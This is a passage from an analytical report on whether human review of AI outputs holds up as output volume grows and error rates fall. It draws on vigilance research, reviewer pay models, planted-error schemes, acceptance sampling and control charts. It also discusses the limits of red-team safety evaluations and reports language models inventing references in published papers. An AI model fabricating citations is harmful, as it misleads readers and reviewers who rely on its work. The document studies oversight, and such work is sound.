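The number of reviews doesn't show whether reviewers still catch errors, and the evidence on that is worse. Naito cites a finding that about one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, and at USENIX Security, a computer-security conference, contained at least two references that a language model had probably invented. Reviewers could have caught any of these by looking up the reference, so they were poor at detecting this kind of defect. Overload may not be the cause, because reviewers may never have looked up references, even in quieter years, since authors seldom made them up until recently.

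According to research that Naito cites, the number of indexed scientific articles was already growing faster than the number of active researchers before language models came into wide use. AI has added to this imbalance, but nobody appears to have measured how much of the present reviewing load is due to AI.

### Patents

In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as in November. Naito, who reports the figure, says only that trade press linked the increase to AI-assisted drafting. Of the cases here, this one has the weakest evidence about its cause. A few large applicants or a change in the rules could also explain such a sudden jump, and one month is too short to show a trend.

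Unlike the other cases, patent offices provide a measurement of what happens when reviewers get less time. Naito cites a study of patent examiners whose promotions cut the hours they could spend on each application. After promotion they searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. Promoted examiners have, if anything, more experience than before, so inexperience can't explain the decline. The study did not involve AI, but it supports premise 3 better than any count of submissions does, and it shows that hurried examiners err towards approval.

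### Code

Some of the largest figures on code review come from companies that sell tools for it. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, gathers several and notes the conflict of interest. Faros AI tracked 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams as the teams moved from low to high use of AI. It reported these changes:

| Measure | Change reported by Faros AI |
|---|---|
| Median time a change spent in review | up 441.5% |
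| Changes merged with no review | up 31.3% |
| Average size of a change written by agents | 51% larger |
| Incidents (failures in use) per merged change | up 242.7% |

Osmani concludes from the second row that reviewers could not keep up and teams began merging code unread. That may be right, but a 31.3% rise is hard to interpret without the starting rate. If 10% of changes had no review before, about 13% have none now.

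The fivefold increase in review time in the first row could come from a much smaller increase in reviewing work, because most of the time a change spends in review may be waiting. By the queueing formula in the previous section, when a team's load rises by a third, from 70% to 93% of capacity, its average wait grows about as much as Faros AI reports.

The rise in incidents is harder to explain away. Larger changes should cause more incidents per change, but if incidents had grown only in proportion to size, they would have risen by about half. Faros AI found that they more than tripled. Teams that adopt AI heavily may differ in other ways, or may have changed other things at the same time. But if the figure holds up, it comes closer than anything else in this collection to measuring defects that got past review.

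GitClear, another vendor, found that daily users of AI produced about four times as much code as non-users, while their productivity was only about 12% higher than their own a year earlier. Osmani reads the gap between the two numbers as extra code that somebody now has to review for little benefit. However, the fourfold figure comes from comparing different people, while the 12% figure comes from comparing the same people over time. Strong developers were more likely to use AI, as GitClear's Bill Harding acknowledges, so part of the fourfold difference probably existed before any of them used it.

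Research on public projects is more reassuring. As the previous section noted, unreviewed merges of agent-written changes became less common in the projects that Agarwal and colleagues examined. Osmani mentions another 2026 paper, in which reviewers had abandoned 38% of the agent-written changes that projects rejected. Those reviewers may well have been overloaded, but the changes they abandoned were rejected rather than merged unread.

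Both sets of findings could be true. Inside a company, a colleague with a deadline is waiting for the change, and approving it is the easiest way to deal with it. In a public project, the change often comes from a stranger, and a busy maintainer can ignore it. curl has made that easier by limiting each contributor to two open proposals at a time, whether or not they used AI. Stenberg introduced the limit in October after a steep rise in AI-aided changes. He suspected that some of the contributors did not understand what their agents had written.

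### Who pays for the checking

Nearly all these institutions, except the companies in Faros AI's data, accept work from anyone, and in every case the person who sends it does little of the work of checking it. Suppose a bounty hunter can generate a report for $2, and one report in 1,000 earns $5,000. The average report then brings in $5, so the hunter profits by sending as many as possible. If staff need half an hour to check each report, they spend 500 hours to find one real flaw.

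In this example, halving the reward lowers the average return to $2.50, so sending is still profitable. Requiring a demonstration that costs the sender another $5 makes it unprofitable. GitHub did both, and the demonstration requirement is probably more useful, at least until AI makes demonstrations cheap too. Money isn't the only motive, though, since reports to curl multiplied after it stopped paying for them.

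A demonstration also filters out only some unwanted reports. Anthropic sent the curl maintainers files for reproducing its 45 findings, and 41 of them did identify a problem. But the maintainers had to spend time deciding whether each problem was a vulnerability, which the files could not show.

Senders can do more of the checking themselves. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft cut thousands of raw AI findings down to 99 checked reports before sending them to six open-source projects. The companies that had chosen to run the scan did this checking, and they could have reduced it by running a smaller scan.

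## Why reviewers miss errors even when they have time

Since the Second World War, psychologists have found that people who look for occasional problems miss many of them even when nobody hurries them. Overload, the cause given in Premise 3, is therefore probably not the only reason reviewers miss defects, and an institution may not be able to restore good review just by limiting its volume. The causes identified in these experiments probably apply to code and contracts too, but the percentages don't carry over directly because most of the experiments used dials or pictures.

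### Long sessions

British airborne radar observers hunting submarines in World War II missed more signals the longer they watched, even though they were well trained and motivated. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. He had people watch a pointer that moved round a dial in small steps, about one a second, and report the occasional double step. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Academies, reports that accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. In later experiments, at least half of the loss came within the first 15 minutes.

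Mackworth also tried remedies, which Klein and Feltmate (2025) describe in *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of this research. A half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline. Urging people to pay attention had no effect, which is discouraging for any organisation that relies mainly on telling reviewers to be careful.

Researchers still disagree about why reviewers miss more errors the longer they work. Reviewers may get worse at telling errors from correct outputs, or they may only become more reluctant to report doubtful cases. Reluctant reviewers could catch more errors by flagging more outputs, though they would also raise more false alarms. Reviewers who have become worse at recognizing errors would need a rest.

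A code reviewer works at their own pace and can reread a line, whereas the double step on Mackworth's dial was gone in a second. In some experiments with complex displays, performance hardly declined over several hours, though people still missed many signals. Long sessions are therefore probably less of a problem for people reviewing text than for radar observers.

### Rare errors

The rarity of errors may matter more. In 2005 the psychologists Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search for targets in images resembling airport baggage scans, with no time limit. *The Impact of Target Base Rate on Training and Transfer of Learning* (Madhavan, Gonzalez and Brown, 2013) reports that people missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Wolfe and colleagues attributed the increase to people giving up each search sooner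 after a long run of images without targets.

*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, the study added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists. About 1% of the mammograms they read showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 added cases in one session, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed only 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six radiologists in that session, so those seven were not too faint to see.

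The six radiologists knew that the second session was an experiment, which could have made them more careful. Evans and colleagues reply that people should try harder when they believe the patients are real. The false alarm rate was also higher in the second session (27% against 20%), though the difference was not statistically significant. Much of the effect may therefore come from a change in how readily radiologists flag a doubtful case. That could explain why an earlier laboratory study found no effect of rarity on radiologists' overall accuracy, since overall accuracy can stay the same when radiologists miss fewer cancers but raise more false alarms.

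People also seem to adjust to how often each kind of target appears. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a screening game with 78 forbidden items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If an AI system often makes small slips and very occasionally invents a legal precedent, its reviewers might learn to find the slips but miss the invented precedents.

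In the first section's example, the office reviewer always detected 80% of the defective reports. If these findings apply to reading, that rate would fall as the AI improved, even if the reviewer had unlimited time for each report.

### Approving by habit

Some misses happen after the person has already seen the problem. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, a 2007 paper, had 20 people look for a tool among photographs of other objects and press one key if they saw it and another if they didn't. Ten of them could also press a third key to reverse their previous answer. These were the miss rates:

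| Share of images with a tool | No chance to correct | Chance to correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

With the third key, the effect of rarity was no longer statistically significant. Fleck and Mitroff conclude that people had often noticed the tool but had already pressed the usual key. When other researchers penalised very fast answers to slow people down, miss rates stayed fairly high.

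People in this experiment answered in under three seconds on average. Their task was quite like using a coding agent that asks permission before each command, and very different from reading a mammogram, which takes 30 to 90 seconds. A user who has approved a hundred harmless commands may approve the next one before taking it in. A correction key would help only if the command can be undone, and some commands, such as deleting files, often can't be.

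A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users have stopped reading. If 98 of 100 requests are harmless, an attentive user approves 98 of them, but an inattentive user might also approve 98 by refusing two at random. To tell them apart, someone would have to check which requests each user refused.

Attention can also wander during a search. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. A correction key would not help someone who never noticed the target.

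### Trusting the machine

When an AI system gives a verdict on an output, the reviewer may rely on it and look less closely. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed decades of research on such over-reliance in 2010. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) summarises the finding as two kinds of error: errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not flag it, and errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation. Research on AI-assisted diagnosis in 2023 found that wrong AI results could lead radiologists to make mistakes they would otherwise have avoided.

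Asking the AI to explain itself gives reviewers only limited help. Karen Feigh, who studies automated decision aids at Georgia Tech, discusses two studies of this in the Kansas Press Association's *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026). In one, simple explanations did not fix over-reliance. In the other, the AI's reasoning helped people catch mistakes on easy questions but not on hard ones.

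People can misjudge AI even after using it for some time. In a 2025 randomised trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, experienced software developers expected AI tools to make them more than 20% faster. The tools made them 19% slower, and afterwards the developers still believed they had saved time. The tools have improved a great deal since, so the 19% figure is out of date, but people may still misjudge how much the tools help.

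Reviewers can also trust a system too little. Qi and Wang cite research on shop managers who distrusted a pricing system and ignored recommendations that would have raised revenue. A reviewer with the same distrust would probably check thoroughly and waste time on outputs that were fine.

### Knowing when to stop

A person writing a report generally knows when it is finished, or at least good enough. Feigh points out that checking has no such natural end, because the reviewer doesn't know whether an error exists, where it might be or what form it would take. A reviewer who finds one error has to correct it and recheck the work, which may still contain another.

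This complicates premise 2, which treats the time needed to review an output properly as roughly fixed. A reviewer who finds nothing in a contract after 20 minutes could stop or spend two more hours on the clauses that looked fine. The reviewer has to decide when to stop, and the search experiments suggest that people stop sooner after a long run of finding nothing. An office could set a minimum time per output or a list of things to check, but neither would establish that the output is correct.

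Feigh adds that checking is discouraging work. Writing produces visible progress, whereas an hour of checking may show only that nothing was wrong. An employer that can't see how carefully people checked has to find another way to make careful checking worthwhile.

### Paying for care

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, model this as a problem of pay. An AI system produces a wrong output with probability p. A reviewer chooses an effort e between 0 and 1 and, if the output is wrong, catches and corrects the error with probability q(e). The final output is wrong only if the AI makes an error and the reviewer misses it, so:

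final accuracy = 1 − p(1 − q(e))

With p at 10% and q(e) at 80%, accuracy is 98%. With p at 1%, it is 99% even if the reviewer does nothing.

Suppose the employer pays R for every output that turns out to be right, and effort costs the reviewer c(e). The reviewer chooses e to maximise:

R × (1 − p(1 − q(e))) − c(e)

A reviewer gains from trying harder until the extra expected income equals the extra cost, which is the point where R × p × q′(e) = c′(e). Here q′(e) and c′(e) are the rates at which the chance of catching an error and the cost of effort rise with effort. As with the bonus in the second section, R has to grow tenfold to keep effort the same when p falls to a tenth of its value. Yin and colleagues prove that under any pay scheme linear in accuracy, expected pay per output must be at least C/p, where C depends on the effort the employer wants. This minimum grows without limit as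 p approaches zero.

For a numerical case, take the functions that Yin and colleagues use in their examples, q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, and measure everything in dollars. The condition becomes R = e/p. An employer who wants reviewers to catch 80% of errors needs e = 0.8, which costs the reviewer 32 cents an output. The employer has to pay far more than that:

| AI error rate | Payment for each correct output | Expected pay per output | Errors caught in 1,000 outputs | Pay per error caught |
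|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $8 | $7.84 | 80 | $98 |
| 1% | $80 | $79.84 | 8 | $9,980 |
| 0.1% | $800 | $799.84 | 0.8 | $999,800 |

Each time the error rate falls tenfold, catching one error takes about a hundred times as much work, because each output takes ten times as much work to review and yields, on average, a tenth as many errors.

The model does not allow negative payments, and its conclusions depend heavily on that assumption. Suppose p is 1% and the employer instead pays a flat fee and fines the reviewer $80 for every missed error. The incentive is the same as before. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors misses an error in 0.2% of outputs, so the expected fine is 16 cents per output, and a fee of 48 cents covers both the expected fine and the effort. If p falls to 0.1%, the fine has to be $800, but the fee is still 48 cents. Professional liability works a little like this. But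 a reviewer who does everything the employer wants still misses one error in five, and few people would risk an $800 fine for an honest mistake on a task that pays 48 cents.

Yin and colleagues also prove a limit for pay rules that are not linear, such as a bonus for a high overall score. For a reviewer who is indifferent to risk, pay must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of 1/p. The logarithm grows much more slowly than 1/p itself, only tripling as p falls from 10% to 0.1%. But their proof assumes that the employer keeps the same pay rule as p falls, and an employer who adjusts the rule can do better.

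Suppose p is 1% and a reviewer checks a batch of 2,000 outputs. The batch starts with about 20 errors, and about four remain if the reviewer catches 80% of them. A bonus of about $770, paid only if no more than six errors remain, makes that level of effort the reviewer's best choice. The bonus costs the employer an average of about 34 cents per output, and pay per output doesn't have to rise as p falls. But the batch has to be ten times larger each time p falls to a tenth of its value, and the employer has to find out whether every output in it is correct, which would leave little need for the reviewer if it could be done cheaply.

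Bastani and Cachon identified the original paradox in 2025, and Yin and colleagues treat it as a special case of the C/p result. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of their research, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a rational firm might respond by delaying better AI, choosing a less reliable system that keeps people alert, or dropping oversight and accepting occasional failures. Where the law requires a human reviewer, a firm that wanted to drop oversight might keep the reviewer in name only.

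Bastani and Cachon also favour AI that is predictably weak at some tasks. In the numerical case, suppose the AI makes 10 errors in 1,000 outputs, all in a recognisable group of 100. The error rate in that group is 10%, so the employer can have reviewers check only those 100 outputs at $7.84 each. This catches the same eight errors as checking all 1,000, but costs $784 instead of $79,840.

### Planting known errors

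Yin and colleagues propose planting errors as a remedy. The employer picks a small random share of outputs, makes the AI's answer wrong on purpose, and pays a bonus whenever the reviewer corrects one of these errors. Because the employer knows the right answers, it can judge the reviewer on these outputs without a second inspection. The reviewer can't tell which outputs contain planted errors, so they have to check every output.

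If ρ is the share of outputs with planted errors and b is the bonus for correcting one, the reviewer now increases effort until ρ × b × q′(e) = c′(e), which doesn't depend on p. With the same functions as before, effort equals ρ × b. If the employer plants errors in 5% of outputs and pays $16 for each one corrected, effort is 0.8. The bonuses cost 64 cents per output on average, whether the AI is wrong one time in ten or one time in a million. Planting errors in 1% of outputs and paying $80 for each correction costs the same.

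Planting errors also takes extra work, because someone has to create each one and make sure nobody uses the spoiled output. Evans and colleagues had to invent names, numbers and records for the patients in their planted mammograms and keep the results out of the hospital's official reports. Reviewers have less time for real outputs too, since planting errors in 5% of a reviewer's work uses about 5% of review capacity.

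The planted errors also have to look like real ones. If reviewers can partly recognise them, and so think an ordinary output has a 4% chance of being planted instead of 5%, their effort on ordinary outputs falls from 0.8 to 0.64. If they can always recognise planted errors, that effort falls to zero. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the AI's own past mistakes, which look natural, but a very accurate AI makes few mistakes to reuse, and a new model may make different ones.

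In experiments with simulated reviewers who responded to pay as the model assumes, planting errors cut the budget needed for a given statistical precision by about 80% in a political survey and 70% in a study of proteins. The savings held up in another test where the simulated reviewers responded only a quarter to three quarters as strongly as the employer expected, but that is still far from testing the scheme on people.

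Psychologists have tested planted targets on people, mostly without bonuses. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a letter T among L shapes, with a T in 10% of the displays. Adding 50 displays, each followed by feedback, helped the students find more of the rare targets in the ordinary displays without significantly raising false alarms. For some students, half of the added displays contained a T, and for the others, all of them did. In further experiments, the benefit seemed to come from making targets feel more common and not from the feedback alone. Planted errors may therefore reduce the rare-target problem as well as the pay problem. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* suggests that both matter. Unequal rewards helped people find rare targets, but how often a target appeared had a stronger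 effect than its reward.

Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies in earlier experiments. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each case. Many countries already require airports to insert fake images of weapons into scans of passengers' bags, but mainly to train and monitor staff.

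Becker and colleagues also had people search for two different letters. Planting one letter more often mainly helped people find that letter. This may be the most serious limitation for AI review, because an employer can plant only the kinds of error it already knows about. Reviewers might become very good at catching invented references but miss a new kind of mistake.

### Fewer errors to miss

An obvious reply to all this is that a better model leaves fewer errors to miss. Reviewers may catch a smaller share of them, yet fewer may get through. The results from Wolfe and colleagues support this when applied to 1,000 items:

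| Items with a target | Share missed | Targets found | Targets missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 7% | 465 | 35 |
| 100 | 16% | 84 | 16 |
| 10 | 30% | 7 | 3 |

The share missed more than quadrupled, but the number missed fell by more than 90%. The AI's error rate also limits how much bad reviewing can matter. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time and reviewers catch 80% of its errors, 2% of outputs still have an error after review. A new model that is wrong less than 2% of the time would do better than that without any review.

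A better AI can lead to worse results when reviewers overrate it. Qi and Wang model a worker with limited time who chooses between putting more effort into each project and completing more projects. If the worker judges the AI correctly, a larger AI system always improves their joint results. If the worker overrates it, a larger system can make the results worse over some range, because the worker withdraws effort faster than the AI improves. Qi and Wang call this the scaling paradox. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 5%, but reviewers who think it has almost stopped making mistakes catch only half of its errors instead of 80%. The share of outputs with an error after review then rises from 2% to 2.5%.

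Correcting the worker's beliefs prevents this in the model. If the worker underrates the AI, results still get better as the AI improves, but more slowly, so underrating it is the safer mistake for quality and output. Qi and Wang don't measure how often real workers overrate AI by enough to cause the paradox. Wolfe and colleagues' results show no such reversal at any step.

The reply also holds only if each remaining error is about as harmful as the old ones were. An AI that stops making spelling mistakes but still occasionally recommends a fatal dose has a much lower error rate but is nearly as dangerous as before. The screening game suggests that reviewers would be especially likely to miss such an error once it had become very rare.

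Reviewers may also lose the skill they need for the errors that remain. *The Institutional Window* (2026) presents a model, based on work by Singh and colleagues, in which people learn from the AI's failures and forget when they leave the work to it. To keep their skill constant, people have to work on at least this share of cases themselves:

γ/(φp + γ)

Here p is again the AI's error rate, φ is how fast people learn from its failures and γ is how fast their skill fades. If people learn ten times as fast as they forget, they have to work on half the cases when the AI is wrong 10% of the time, and 91% when it is wrong 1% of the time. For radiology, the paper's estimate is more than nine cases in ten. The required share rises as AI improves unless checking a correct output teaches people as much as diagnosing a failure. Most firms adopt AI to avoid doing this much of the work by hand, so they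 would probably let the skill fade.

The falling detection rate also makes the AI's improvement harder to measure. In Wolfe and colleagues' results, as targets became ten times rarer, from 100 to 10 per 1,000, the number people found fell twelvefold, from 84 to 7. An office that counted only the errors its reviewers found would overestimate its AI's improvement.

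## What checking a sample can and cannot show

An office can estimate how often its AI goes wrong by having people thoroughly check a random sample of the outputs. This is the oldest reply to the collapse argument. Telephone engineers worked out much of the mathematics in the 1920s, when they had more parts than anyone could inspect.

### How large a sample has to be

Suppose a share p of all outputs is defective and someone inspects n of them at random. The defect rate in the sample will differ from p by chance, typically by about √(p(1 − p)/n), which statisticians call the standard error. About 95% of samples fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate. Setting that distance equal to e, the largest error the office will accept, and solving for n gives:

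n ≈ z²p(1 − p)/e²

To measure a defect rate of about 5% to within one percentage point at 95% confidence (z = 1.96), the office needs to check 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01², or about 1,825 outputs.

The formula doesn't contain the total number of outputs, because it assumes that the total is much larger than the sample. A standard correction for smaller totals lowers the requirement a little:

| Outputs produced | Sample needed | Share inspected |
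|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,543 | 15% |
| 100,000 | 1,792 | 1.8% |
| 1 million | 1,822 | 0.18% |
| 1 billion | 1,825 | 0.0002% |

At three minutes each, 1,825 checks take 91 hours. The company in the second section needed 625 full-time reviewers to read everything. With 23 reviewers, it could spend half an hour on each sampled output and finish in a week.

The extra time is useful because a larger sample doesn't correct an inspector's mistakes. The office reviewer in the first section caught 80% of defective reports and wrongly flagged 10% of good ones. If 5% of reports are defective, that reviewer flags 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 13.5% of all reports, regardless of sample size. An office that knows both rates can calculate the true defect rate from the share flagged: (0.135 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 0.05. But detection rates fall when defects are rare, so the office would have to measure both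 rates on a similar mix of good and bad reports.

The sample also has to be random. *Acceptance Sampling for Agent Output*, a software engineering blog post on tianpan.co, describes a team that receives forty code changes from its agents, reviews the six that touch payments, skims a few more and merges the rest. Reading the payment changes first may be sensible, but the team can't tell from them how often the other changes are wrong.

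### The defects nobody sampled

Checking a sample can give a precise estimate of the defect rate but still miss nearly all the defects. At a 5% defect rate, a sample of 1,792 out of 100,000 outputs contains only about 90 of the 5,000 defective ones. A hospital couldn't accept that many undetected errors in drug doses, even if it knew the error rate precisely.

Serious failures are usually much rarer than 5%, which makes them hard even to measure. If a failure occurs at rate p, the chance of seeing none in n independent checks is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate still reasonably consistent with a clean sample, which for small p is close to 3/n (the rule of three). *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact numbers: with 95% confidence, 29 clean trials put the rate below 10%, 299 put it below 1%, and 2,995 put it below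 0.1%.

Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 100,000 outputs fail takes about 300,000 checks with no failures. At three minutes each, those checks take 15,000 hours, or seven and a half working years for one person. If one check finds a failure, the number needed rises to about 474,000. Even then, a company that releases 100,000 outputs a day could be releasing one failure every day.

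Safety tests of language models often use small samples. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examines eight sets of prompts that testers use to provoke harmful answers. The largest has 2,100 prompts, so a perfect result shows only that the rate of harmful answers is below 0.14%, or about 1 in 700. On a smaller set of 313 prompts, a model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts would get a perfect score 73% of the time.

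Researchers can sometimes estimate the risk of failures too rare to appear in a sample. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates the probability, however small, that the model would give the harmful answer to each test query. The highest of these probabilities rise in a regular pattern as the number of queries grows, so the researchers could measure the pattern in 900 queries and extend it to 90,000. For misuse, 86% of their forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is accurate enough to tell a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-thousand one, but not to certify a precise limit.

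The forecasts depend on the 900 queries resembling the 90,000. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) tested the method on toxic prompts from real conversations, scoring each by the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. Such errors occur when real use includes a rare kind of input that the sample missed. The paper's remedy is to train models so that a small sample better predicts their worst failures, which it reports doing with little or no loss of performance.

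### When the measured rate stops applying

An overall defect rate depends on the mix of work sampled. Suppose 90% of a company's AI outputs are summaries, of which 2% are defective, and 10% are contracts, of which 32% are defective. A random sample of everything gives a defect rate of 5%, which is misleading because it describes neither the summaries nor the contracts. If contracts later grow to 30% of the work, the overall rate rises to 11%, even though the AI is no worse at either task.

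The company could sample each kind of work separately. With 40 kinds of work, each with a defect rate near 5%, it would need about 73,000 checks to measure every rate to within one percentage point. The number of checks needed therefore grows with the variety of the work, but hardly with its volume. If a company uses AI for new tasks every month, its reviewers may fall behind again.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), which concerns tests for safety-related AI, points out that a team often already has many test cases, but in different proportions from the situations the system will meet. Running them all gives a precise estimate of the failure rate for that mix of cases, which may differ from the failure rate in use.

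The formula also assumes that outputs are independent, but an agent's outputs depend on one another. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the outputs of a deployed model as a dependent process that adapts to its users and tools. If an agent misunderstands a request at the start of a session, everything it writes afterwards may be wrong. If someone samples 73 sessions of 25 outputs each, 1,825 in all, and the correlation between outputs in the same session is 0.2, the sample is only as informative as about 315 independent outputs (1,825/(1 + 24 × 0.2)). The margin of error grows from 1 percentage point to 2.4. Taking one output from each of 1,825 sessions would avoid this increase.

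One sample is not enough because conditions change. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) suggests recording how a model responds under given conditions and measuring how far later responses depart from that record. One measure, total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute changes in each response's share. If a model refused a certain request 70% of the time last month and 50% this month, the distance is 0.2. Nobody has to judge whether any answer was right, so this check takes little work, but it also doesn't show whether the model got better or worse. A person would still have to look at what changed.

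### Accepting or rejecting a whole batch

Sampling can stop some defects if a bad sample means the whole batch is held back. Two Bell Labs engineers, Dodge and Romig, developed this method, known as acceptance sampling. In *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (1929), they set out to protect the buyer of manufactured goods at the lowest inspection cost. In *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (1941), they published ready-made plans from long use in the Bell telephone system.

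Sampling inspection works on lots, which are groups of items from a common source, preferably made under the same conditions. The buyer chooses a tolerated defect rate for a lot and the chance of accepting a lot with exactly that rate. Dodge and Romig call this chance the consumer's risk and set it at 10%. The producer's risk is the chance that a lot of the usual quality fails the sample check.

One of their plans is for lots of 1,000 with a tolerated defect rate of 3%. An inspector examines 170 items at random. If no more than two are defective, the lot passes. Otherwise the inspector examines the remaining 830 as well. In both cases, good items replace the defective ones found. The chance of passing depends on how many defective items the lot contains:

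| Defective items in a lot of 1,000 | Chance that the lot passes |
|---|---|
| 5 | 96% |
| 10 | 77% |
| 20 | 31% |
| 30 | 9% |
| 50 | 0.5% |

These chances, when plotted, form the plan's operating characteristic curve. The plan is good at catching very bad lots but poor at telling fairly good ones from mediocre ones. A lot with twice the expected defect rate will usually pass.

Dodge and Romig chose a sample of 170 because it minimised the total work. At the 0.45% defect rate they expected, 4.2% of lots fail and the average inspection is 170 + 0.042 × 830 = 205 items per lot. Sampling only 75 items and allowing no defects would protect the buyer equally well, but it would fail 29% of these good lots and raise the average to 340.

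Under this plan, the average defect rate after inspection never exceeds about 0.7%, however bad the incoming lots are, because the worst lots nearly always fail and get a full inspection. But the workload depends on the quality of the lots. If the incoming defect rate rises to 3%, the average inspection rises from 205 items per lot to about 920, and the office needs more than four times as many reviewers. If the number of reviewers is fixed, a queue forms. Dodge and Romig considered the extra inspection useful because its cost gave manufacturers a reason to fix their production.

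With acceptance sampling, too, the number of inspections rises in proportion to volume unless the lots also grow. The company with 100,000 outputs a day could divide them into 100 lots and, if they were as good as Bell's parts, inspect about 20,500 outputs. That takes 128 reviewers instead of 625. In Naito's terms this is a change of level, and 30% annual growth would bring the number of reviewers back to 625 in about six years. Larger lots reduce the share of outputs that must be inspected, because the sample grows more slowly than the lot. The standard tables that tianpan.co cites call for 50 items from a lot of 500 but only 125 from a lot of 3,200. However, a larger lot is more likely to mix different kinds of work, and there is more to inspect when it fails.

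The calculations assume that the inspector never misses a defect. If the inspector catches only 80%, the chance of passing a lot with 30 defective items roughly doubles, to about 20%, and some defects remain in failed lots even after every item is inspected. Dodge and Romig also warn that sampling may be unsuitable for vital characteristics when inspecting every item is feasible. This suggests having people check the riskiest AI outputs regardless of the sample.

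### Correcting the process

Walter Shewhart, another Bell Labs engineer, used samples to detect when something had gone wrong in production. On his control chart, a factory plots the results of successive samples against two limits, usually three standard errors above and below the long-run average. Points inside the limits are probably ordinary chance variation, but a point outside them probably has a specific cause that somebody should look for, such as a worn tool. *It Is Not My Code Anymore* (2026), which applies the history of industrial quality to AI-written software, dates this work to 1924.

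Suppose an office checks a sample of 400 AI reports a day and usually finds about 20 defective. The standard error is √(400 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 4.4 reports, so limits set three standard errors from the average are 7 and 33. A day with 27 defective reports is within the normal range, but a day with 36 needs a special explanation. If a new version of the model raised the defect rate from 5% to 8%, the chart would typically show it within two or three days. A rise to 6% would take more than a month to show. If the office produced 100,000 reports a day, about 1,000 extra defective reports would go out daily during that time.

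W. Edwards Deming applied Shewhart's methods to American manufacturing during the Second World War and taught them in Japan from 1950. His book *Out of the Crisis*, which *Deming's 14 Points* dates to 1986, summarises his advice to managers. His third point, as worded in the Institute for Manufacturing's *Deming's 14 points*, is to "cease dependence on inspection to achieve quality" by building quality into the product. Deming still wanted factories to check samples, which control charts need, and to use what they found to change how they worked. He also warned against adjusting the process after every defect, because reacting to chance variation tends to make results worse.

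For AI, the process includes the model, its instructions, the documents it reads and the tools it uses. Suppose 1% of an agent's reports have the wrong currency because its instructions are ambiguous. A sample of 400 would contain about four of these, and the chance of seeing none is under 2%. Rewriting the instructions also removes the error from the reports nobody reads, whereas correcting the sampled reports would fix only four out of 1,000 a day. The OpenAI team that turned its Friday clean-ups into mechanical rules was doing roughly what Deming recommended, and so was Knuth with his list of known errors.

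Sampling's best reply to premise 4 of the collapse argument is that finding and fixing the cause of defects in a sample reduces defects without anyone or anything checking each output. This works only if the fault appears in the sample, which a rare one may never do, and if someone can change its cause. An office can rewrite its instructions, but a fault in the model itself may be fixable only by the company that trained it.

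### How far AI resembles a factory

tianpan.co calls the correspondence between factory lots and agents' output "almost embarrassingly direct". It is fairly direct for an agent that writes 500 summaries of customer complaints a day from the same instructions. The summaries have a common source, they are similar in kind, and a bad one does limited harm. Much other AI work lacks at least one of these properties.

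An inspector with a gauge can check whether a bolt is wider than its specification allows, and a second inspector will nearly always agree. Reviewers of a legal memo or a research summary often have no such gauge. If two careful reviewers disagree about one report in ten, a measured defect rate of 5% depends heavily on which of them measured it, and a larger sample won't resolve their disagreement. *It Is Not My Code Anymore* accordingly supports statistical evaluation only "when the populations and measurements are justified".

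Factories also make the same thing repeatedly, while a general-purpose model keeps getting new requests. Futurium's *You Cannot Inspect Safety Into a System* contrasts aviation, where the first passenger and the millionth fly in the same aircraft under the same conditions, with AI, where users bring prompts that developers never imagined. The post concludes that safety has to come from a model's internal design, and promotes its author's own technology for this without giving evidence that it works. A commenter replied that mature high-risk industries combine careful design with monitoring and later oversight. That seems closer to the historical record, and Deming's own method relied on continued measurement.

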